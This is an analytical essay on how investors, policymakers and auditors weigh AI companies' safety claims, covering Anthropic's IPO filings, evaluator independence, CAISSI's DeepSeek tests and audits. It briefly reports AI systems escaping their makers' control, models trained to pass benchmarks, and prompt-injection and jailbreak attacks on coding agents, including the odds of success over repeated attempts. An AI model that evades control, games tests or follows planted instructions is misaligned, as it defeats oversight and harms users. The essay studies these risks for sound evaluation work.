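Reframe Venture, an organisation that promotes responsible investment, surveyed 56 venture investors on how they handle AI risk between September 2025 and February 2026, with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute. In *Pioneering VC Survey*, Fehlinger (2026) reported that 73% of them thought companies with stronger responsible AI and data practices were more likely to succeed financially. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, Reframe's research lead added that only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good and 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, but 74%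 felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general.

Fewer than half of investors included responsible AI in their due diligence, according to UK Private Capital (2026), an industry association, so fewer than half could have run technical safety checks as part of it. The share that did is probably much lower, since an investor can include responsible AI by asking the founder a question or two.

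With 56 respondents, 14% is eight people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 73%, and this sample wasn't random. The organisers distributed the survey through the Reframe and ImpactVC communities, whose members already care about responsible or social-impact investing, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025). Reframe Venture said in its *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) that it had 50 replies and hoped for 100.

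The sponsors also gain from both findings. Reframe sells membership and offers training in responsible AI, and its ideal customers are investors who believe responsible AI makes money but feel unqualified. The 73% is less reliable than the low self-ratings, because both the sample and the sponsors' interest would push it up. If investors who joined a responsible-investment network mostly doubt their own ability to assess AI risk, the rest of the industry is unlikely to be much better at it, although people who know a subject may judge themselves more harshly.

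The same partners released a due diligence toolkit in December 2025, with support from the software company Zendesk. It contains questions for investors to adapt to a company's sector and stage. The questions cover the company's strengths and blind spots, how much it depends on outside suppliers and models, and whether it could lose control of its own models and data. Reframe describes the toolkit as a first version and a guide to what is worth asking, rather than a form to send to founders.

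The question about suppliers suits the coding agent, because its resistance to planted instructions depends heavily on whose model it runs on and which model answers when a filter triggers. But investors who ask it get only the founder's answer. If they want something they can check, they could request the items listed in UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026): exact scores on outside benchmarks, the scores of off-the-shelf models on the same tests, the product's performance on adversarial inputs, and its error rate in real use and how the company measures it. Even an investor who isn't an engineer can notice when a founder has no figure for that error rate.

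### Safe Superintelligence before its first product

Sometimes investors have no product to ask about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its stated goal is an AI that could do everything people can do without threatening humanity. *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company had ten employees in September 2024, when it raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, and that it raised another $2 billion seven months later at a valuation of $32 billion.

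In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SSI still had no product. It had no revenue either, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which added that several news organisations put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. The same report cites the Wall Street Journal as crediting SSI's earlier valuation to its outstanding reputation. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and might be close to showing its first product.

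Early investors had little to judge except the founders. Sutskever's record begins with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI. That record is strong evidence that he can produce important research, but weaker evidence that he can make a superintelligent system safe, since nobody has ever built one.

Nvidia had more evidence, because Safe Superintelligence showed it some confidential research before the deal. Other investors can't tell whether that research concerned safety, capability, or how well the work would run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. It had already bought into the company in 2025, and Safe Superintelligence had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. Investors would need to know what Nvidia saw before treating its stake as a technical endorsement.

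The valuation also doesn't measure how confident investors were that the company would succeed. Ignoring later share sales and the time value of money, a 1% chance of a company worth $3.2 trillion is worth $32 billion, so investors could accept that valuation while believing that the company would almost certainly fail.

### Whether investors were judging safety at all

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that due diligence could help govern AI, along with insurance, audits and purchasing rules, because investors who understand the risks will move money towards safer companies. They describe an investor's decision with a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

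RAV = E(X) − λσ(X).

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns might vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose a stake has an expected return of 100 and a standard deviation of 150. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values it at 100 − 0.5 × 150 = 25. If her λ falls to 0.2 during a wave of enthusiasm, she values it at 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 70, although nothing about the company has changed. Tomei and colleagues think hype has this effect on AI investment.

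Safety enters the formula only through the investor's own returns. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $1,000 of damage, and the investor's share of the resulting fines and lost sales would be $100. Her expected return falls by $5, which correctly reflects her own risk but is only a tenth of the $50 in expected damage.

Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. Their case is strongest where customers or courts make companies pay for harm. The investors in Reframe's survey seem to reason this way, since the question most of them agreed with was about financial success. A buyer of the coding agent should therefore read a large funding round as a sign that the company will probably still be around next year to fix the agent's faults, but not as evidence of whether the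 agent follows planted instructions.

### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Founders who lie to private investors commit fraud, but an investor who sues usually has to prove that they lied knowingly or recklessly and that she relied on the lie. The rules for public offerings are stricter. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling its shares, misstates an important fact or omits one needed to avoid misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

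The sums can be much larger than the state penalties in the Grok lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion. If a false statement had inflated the offering price by 10%, buyers could have claims of up to about $8 billion. That would be a large F in the earlier condition for honesty, q(V + F) > G, but its effect would still depend on q, because somebody has to discover the falsehood.

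The government doesn't vouch for what a company says in its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The Securities and Exchange Commission allowed the sale to go ahead when it declared the registration effective on 18 November. Investors who take this for official approval of a company's safety statements are making the same mistake as customers who read too much into a SOC 2 badge.

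### How Anthropic told investors it had met a safety threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which can be met in two ways. The first is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For this second test, it must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling the rate fits two years' progress into one, so in the policy's example a ninefold gain in a year becomes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

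Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what Anthropic told investors about this in three versions of its registration statement. On 26 October the company warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to identify one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, noted that Anthropic also said in the 2 November version that it had not found any current model to exceed the threshold and had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

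In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the sentence about current models, which doesn't necessarily mean that one of them had met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have done so, though it was uncertain. The two documents can both be right, because the filing is about the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

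Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's blog could have missed the determination. Anthropic may have planned to announce it later, since it said further reports would follow, but it had a legal reason to tell investors before the sale.

Changes to a filing are also easier to trace than changes to a blog post. The regulator's public database keeps every version, so Zinner could see exactly what changed. Before the change of 2 November, for example, a reader would have thought late detection was only a possibility, when it had already happened. American courts have sometimes found this kind of hypothetical warning misleading, so lawyers have a strong reason to correct it. A company can leave the same sentence in a blog post for years, or quietly rewrite it.

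Lawyers fill filings with warnings because leaving one out is riskier than including it. Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research. It would probably have included that warning whether it thought the danger was large or small, so the warning is almost no evidence of which it believed. The statement "We have met this threshold" is much stronger evidence, because a company that hadn't made that determination would be taking a serious legal risk by saying so.

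Even so, it is a statement about expectations, which the law treats more leniently than statements of fact. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue merely because it proves wrong. The company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis made it misleading. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The evaluator METR saw more of the evidence, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts. Investors therefore have little evidence for checking the company's conclusion.

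Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticised the original filing for playing down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business matter. He also read the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company presented as necessary to keep up with its rivals. If he is right, reaching the threshold where AI builds better AI is both a safety warning and a commercial milestone, so investors could welcome it even if safety researchers find it worrying.

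The share price can't show how buyers interpreted the disclosure. A week after it, Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. The company then set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97. Buyers may have judged the risk to be under control, expected faster research to bring in more money, or ignored the disclosure.

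Shareholders who object can sell, but they can't outvote the founders. A company organised by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the directors. Anyone buying the shares therefore relies on the judgment of the founders and the trustees. These buyers have better legal protection than venture investors, but far less chance to question the founders and trustees before investing.

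## How policymakers decide whose safety claims to accept

Policymakers decide for people who, unlike shareholders, can't sell their stake in a company they distrust, and they often work from summaries that someone else wrote. Researchers have run several good experiments on how officials use such summaries. These covered topics such as school meals and tax reminders, and none concerned AI, so applying their results to AI safety claims is an inference.

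### What officials do with evidence

Officials act on research when someone presents it to them. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited about half of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

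In one experiment, 764 Brazilian officials could give up tickets in a prize lottery to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for studies with larger samples. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their beliefs after seeing a result.

Neither experiment shows how much it mattered who presented the evidence. Researchers from Columbia, Harvard and a leading Brazilian university organised the tax session with an association the mayors already trusted. Hjort and colleagues say the credibility of different sources remains an open question.

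Officials seem to pay much less attention to how researchers got a result than to how big it is. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of invented programmes and asked which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers varied 15 facts about each programme at random.

| Change in the programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
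|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| A statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

A large effect increased officials' support for a programme about as much when the evidence came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. Officials also rated the evidence as more trustworthy when the effect was large, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. An official who reads that a filter blocks 99% of attacks may likewise assume that whoever measured it was careful. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, so the sample may be unusual, though the volunteers probably care more about research than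 their colleagues do.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far people move when they see a new result. Their 400 respondents came mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, and about a fifth were policymakers. The rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Respondents estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented results from new studies, and estimated again. In the simplest case, the correct revision is

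new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate), where k = u² / (u² + s²).

Here u is the standard deviation of the person's own estimate and s is that of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, with u = 1, and a study finds 4. If the study is equally precise (s = 1), k is 0.5 and she should move to 3. If its standard deviation is twice as large (s = 2), k is 0.2 and she should move only to 2.4.

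Vivalt and Coville found that respondents didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies, and that they revised their beliefs more after good news than after equally bad news. They calculate that the two biases together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% too large and make the range she considers plausible 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers in how they revised their beliefs, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes. Respondents took better account of precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval. Giving the number of scenarios tested, such as 40, next to the failure rate may therefore help an official judge an AI safety claim more than a margin of error would.

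Officials respond less than they should to the size of a programme's impact when they see one number by itself. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked federal employees how much they would pay for hypothetical programmes. There were 192 participants from 22 agencies, according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences. When a programme's impact doubled, participants valued it only 33% more. Two decision aids raised that to about 53%. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other calculated a yearly cost per person affected. An official choosing between two coding agents could use both aids by putting the agents' failure rates in one table and converting each rate into expected break-ins per year.

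In at least one experiment, the political scientist Carey Doberstein gave policy analysts in a Canadian provincial government summaries of research and randomly changed who some of them were attributed to. The analysts found the same text more credible when it seemed to come from an academic than from a think tank or an advocacy group. Peer reviewers responded similarly to Vernon Smith's name. Trusting academics more may be sensible on average, but in AI the academic label is less reassuring than it looks. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

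### Why governments depend on the firms they oversee

A government can test whether a car is safe by putting a dummy in one and driving it into a wall. It can test a released AI model in a similar way, by attacking it. But the company owns the evidence about how it trained the model, the results of its internal tests and how its staff use unreleased versions, and it employs many of the people who could interpret that evidence.

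The US government has a small office for this work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It gets its information from companies that share it voluntarily and can stop doing so.

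Some officials treat this dependence as natural. A White House official quoted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) said that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires of them. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. That is a fair point about competence, but the companies may still have reasons to break rules they understand.

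Depending on a company for access can distort what officials learn, even if nobody lies. The company chooses which tests to run and when to stop, and an agency that needs its goodwill for next year's access has a reason to be lenient this year. Anthropic gives legitimate reasons for keeping some evidence private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much of what a company withholds falls into each category.

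### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

If the evidence comes mostly from the companies and is often weak, a policymaker could reasonably want to wait for better evidence before writing rules. Early rules can delay useful products, and they risk entrenching bad policy, which is half of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. Officials in the experiments also responded to the size of a claimed effect and hardly at all to the method behind it, so policymakers could overreact to a frightening number from a poor test.

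Hiscott argues that waiting for clear proof of harm makes no sense when the firms that would have to supply the proof have an interest in not finding it. She compares them to the tobacco industry but acknowledges that the comparison is limited because some AI leaders publicize the risks of their own technology. She adds that they may do so partly to gain influence over the rules.

Both sides can be right, depending on whether waiting produces evidence. Suppose a type of model has a 20% chance of causing harm that costs 100, and a strict rule costing 30 would prevent all of it. Imposing the rule now costs 30, while never imposing it costs 20 on average. Now suppose the regulator can wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, and impose the rule only if it is. In the 20% of cases where the danger is real, the rule costs 30 and the harm done in the meantime costs perhaps 10. Waiting therefore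 costs 8 on average, which makes it the best of the three options.

If nobody produces the evidence during that year, however, her expected loss returns to 20. A rule that made companies produce it could reduce her expected loss by up to 12, even if the rule prevented no harm directly. Waiting is also a mistake when harm is likely and comes quickly. If the chance of harm is 50%, and 60 of the 100 units of harm would occur in the first year, her expected loss is 45 if she waits and 30 if she acts now. These numbers are invented, and much of the actual disagreement is about which of them are realistic.

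Most of Hiscott's proposals are meant to produce the missing evidence. She wants developers to register models, document risky behaviour and report what they did about it, and she wants independent institutes to study the risks. She calls these process rules and says they burden companies far less than rules about what they may sell. That is probably true for a large lab, which already writes much of this down, but the burden would be heavier for a small developer. The rules would also achieve little if companies could satisfy them with documents that sound reassuring but don't support their own conclusions.

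### The search for trusted evaluators

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the heads of the largest labs called for outside checks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Elon Musk wanted rival companies to test each other's models. The White House preferred the industry to police itself, which made the industry's choice of evaluators especially important.

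Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top companies. METR drew particular attention for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded a lot of AI risk research. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked in the labs are well placed to evaluate their models.

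METR is funded by donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it does use large amounts of free tokens to run the companies' models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR also had only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

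Gyges's evidence about funding is weaker. Gyges traces money from investors in Anthropic through a charitable foundation and a RAND Corporation programme to a $10 million grant for METR, but concedes that there is no proof the foundation intended METR to get the money.

Evaluators proposed rules for deciding whose safety claims to accept. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, said that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asked companies to embed several evaluator organisations and let them say where they disagree.

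Bak-Coleman was not persuaded. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he listed gaps in the forum's detailed standard. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will invite it back.

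A policymaker can use that list without accepting Bak-Coleman's conclusion that AI companies have captured these evaluations. She can ask an evaluator which team members have job offers from the company, a question that is easy to answer honestly.

### When an affiliation is a reason for doubt

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR on other grounds, saying that METR's chief executive had supported "fringe ideological positions like open borders" and that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. It described METR as part of an emerging class of partisan experts who want to oversee technology.

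One way to sort these complaints is by whether the affiliation could bias the evaluator's report, and in which direction. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to call its models safe whether or not they are, which pushes the likelihood ratio of "safe" towards 1. A view on immigration gives an evaluator no obvious reason to misreport a test. Ties to effective altruism could bias a report in either direction, since someone who believes that AI may end humanity could exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends and former colleagues at Anthropic could play it down. Critics of METR have alleged both biases, which would require opposite corrections.

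A finding is more believable when it goes against the evaluator's suspected bias. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who suspects METR of protecting Anthropic should find the second statement more believable, because it was unwelcome to the company, while a reader who suspects METR of alarmism should find the first more believable. Neither suspicion justifies rejecting both. An evaluator could add a mild criticism to look independent, so the reader should still ask for the evidence behind each statement.

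The terms of a review may matter more than anyone's friendships. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review. But a veto can mislead readers even if everything published is true. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and a company blocks nine in ten of those. About 91% of the published reviews will be favourable, and readers won't know about the blocked ones. METR's later review had better terms because, although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could say whether its findings depended on what was redacted.

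Replacing METR wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that partners with it to bring Claude to businesses. That looks like the kind of commercial tie the forum's letter warned about, and it deserves at least as much attention as a shared office. A rival lab would gain from finding faults, but if it publishes an attack that others can run, they can check the result without trusting the lab.

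Government testers have interests too. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). ABC News reported that critics feared the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring the centre more money and influence.

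No evaluator is both knowledgeable enough and fully independent, so a policymaker does better to use several whose interests conflict. If METR, a commercial tester and a government laboratory all reach the same conclusion about a model, it is hard to attribute that conclusion to any one bias, provided they examined the model separately.

AI labs have begun to give outside evaluators more access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. An official who hears that a lab has "embedded evaluators" should ask what those evaluators can see. Having access also doesn't mean they have found anything yet, a distinction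 Brookings draws in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

### How governments judged DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Within weeks Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app, and Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred it from government devices. Governments mostly said they were worried about data. DeepSeek stored its users' information in China, where the state can require companies to hand it over.

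These decisions relied on the company's location, which was reasonable when the worry was who might later read a user's messages, because no test of the model's answers could show that. But location is weak evidence about how an agent built on R1 behaves, or about the risk to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, where the data never has to reach DeepSeek.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as CAISSI was then called, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so it tested the models, not DeepSeek's app.

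| Question | What the maker's country can show | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Chinese state obtain users' data? | A lot, for the app | Nothing, since the centre didn't test the app |
| Do agents follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks? | Very little | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to do so as those using US frontier models |
| Does the model help with plainly malicious requests after a common jailbreak? | Very little | 94% of the time, against 8% for the US models |
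| Does the model repeat misleading Chinese government narratives? | Something, since Chinese rules control what models may say | Four times as often as the US models |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, but the result that matters for a coding agent is the one on planted instructions. Nobody could have inferred that result from where DeepSeek is based. A ratio of 12 is still incomplete without the underlying failure rates. If the American agents failed 1% of the time, DeepSeek's failed 12%, and if they failed 5% of the time, DeepSeek's failed 60%. A buyer needs to know those rates and which attacks produced them. The ratio also doesn't show that American models are safe, since adaptive attacks often worked on much newer ones in the BrowseSafe++ study.

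Critics such as the developer Eric Hartford objected that the centre had found no hidden code or spying, and that the government was presenting the ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a national threat. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. That interest is a good reason to check the work. Because the weights are public, any competent laboratory can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, which is more than outsiders can do with most claims about closed models. The objection about open models also has some merit, but it bears more on how to interpret the results than on whether they are true. An agency that installs R1 without adding its own safeguards still gets the weaknesses the centre measured.

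These results describe models from 2025. The centre later published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but by August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre's reports had stopped. An official deciding on a newer Chinese model may find that the government's testers have published nothing about it, and it is then easiest to judge the model by its country of origin.

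### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Governments also judge domestic companies by their conduct. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

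Neither ground comes from testing Claude. A test might not have settled the matter, because it can't show how a company will change its model next month. But almost any company that updates its models can influence them, so this ability doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. If another government took "supply-chain risk" as a judgment of Claude's behavior, it would be treating the outcome of a contract dispute as a safety result.

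### What the law requires companies to show

Laws can reduce this reliance on reputation by making companies produce evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

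The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most powerful general-purpose models, requiring their makers to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show compliance. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models with fines, and it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It doesn't have to rely on the company's goodwill to do this, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

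All three laws mainly make companies describe their precautions and follow them. None requires proof that a model is safe, and it isn't clear what such proof would look like. They also focus on very large harms. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. A coding agent that leaks a city's passwords would normally fall far below that threshold.

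Consumer protection law covers more ordinary claims, as in the state suits over Grok, but usually only after someone has relied on them. A city that wants evidence about planted instructions before it buys the agent will have to ask for it in the contract. It could specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the highest failure rate the city will accept, and let the city repeat the test after each update.

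## What audits, threat models and tests add

A city that puts such a test in its contract needs a threat model to specify which attackers it worries about, and somebody has to test the system by running the attacks. Unless the city does all the work itself, it also needs an independent audit to confirm that the maker ran the agreed attacks on the version the city uses.

### What an audit can find

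An auditor draws on a company's claims, records, systems and staff to form an opinion, which should come with a list of what she examined and what she took on trust. A good audit lets readers rule out particular gaps between what the company claims and what it does. For instance, an auditor could confirm that the coding agent's injection filter is running for every customer, which a test on a demonstration copy can't show. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the filter gap it disclosed in August, and an outsider who regularly compared the filters in use with the company's policy might have noticed it sooner.

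Audits mislead when the auditor examines one part of a company and readers apply the conclusion to the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. In one, the auditor examines the flagship product but misses a riskier one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions or a special version for a particular customer. In another, the product changes after the audit even though the model stays the same. For example, in the tougher coding test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack came through the older model that takes over when a filter triggers, so a small change to the rule for switching models could change the failure rate a lot.

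A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still carry it out in pieces when it runs as an agent with tools and a long task. A company may also protect its public service well but guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) poorly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the service's safeguards.

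Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine whole companies. That suits a policymaker, but someone buying one coding agent also needs a narrow audit of that agent, set up as she will use it. Their proposal doesn't cover such audits. It applies to companies that train the most capable models or significantly extend them, and leaves out companies that build on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of one of these companies is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on.

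### What a threat model settles

People build a threat model from what they know about possible attackers, the routes open to them and what the system can reach. The threat model sets the conditions a test has to meet to count as evidence. It can't show that a particular fault is absent from the system, but people can use it to exclude test results that don't bear on the claim.

Without one, a test result means very little. Suppose an attack on the agent succeeds 0.1% of the time, which was Fable 5.1's failure rate for a single attempt on the fixed list. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

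1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success on one try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if he plants instructions on a thousand pages that the agent will read. The formula behind the 63% figure probably overstates it, since it predicts 1.5% for 15 attempts and Anthropic measured 1.0%. Even so, a buyer who hears "0.1%" can't tell whether the risk is negligible or serious without knowing how many tries the attacker gets.

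Threat models fail mostly by leaving something out. The attackers who reached LiteLLM came through a security scanner that its build system ran. A threat model that listed only strangers editing web pages would have missed that route. Further testing wouldn't have exposed the omission, because testers try the attacks the threat model lists. A company can also make its safeguard look good by choosing a weak attacker. The best protection is to have the threat model written or reviewed by someone who would suffer from a breach, such as the buyer's own security staff.

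For some dangers, experts haven't agreed on what to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She also thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, so an auditor could spend months inside a lab without finding a claim precise enough to check.

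### How a company can train for a test

A tester needs a particular version of the system, a set of tasks or attacks, a rule for what counts as a failure and a limit on the number of attempts. The result is a failure rate, and a low rate means frequent failure is unlikely, but only for that version and similar tasks or attacks.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if the system hasn't learned the test. Suppose two agents each block 990 of the 1,000 published attacks in a benchmark. One has learned to ignore instructions in any web page, and blocks 980 of 1,000 new attacks. The other saw the published attacks, or close copies, during training, and blocks only 700 of the new ones. This can happen without cheating, because published tests end up in training data, and engineers who fix the failures a benchmark reveals will often improve the score more than the product.

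Cotra has the same worry about benchmarks that measure alignment, or how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intended. She says it is hard to tell whether a company's training made its models behave better or just taught them to do well on the benchmark.

A tester can look for this problem by running new attacks alongside the published ones and comparing the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use private tests even in the most basic audits. But readers can't inspect the questions in a private test, so they have to trust that the evaluator chose good ones.

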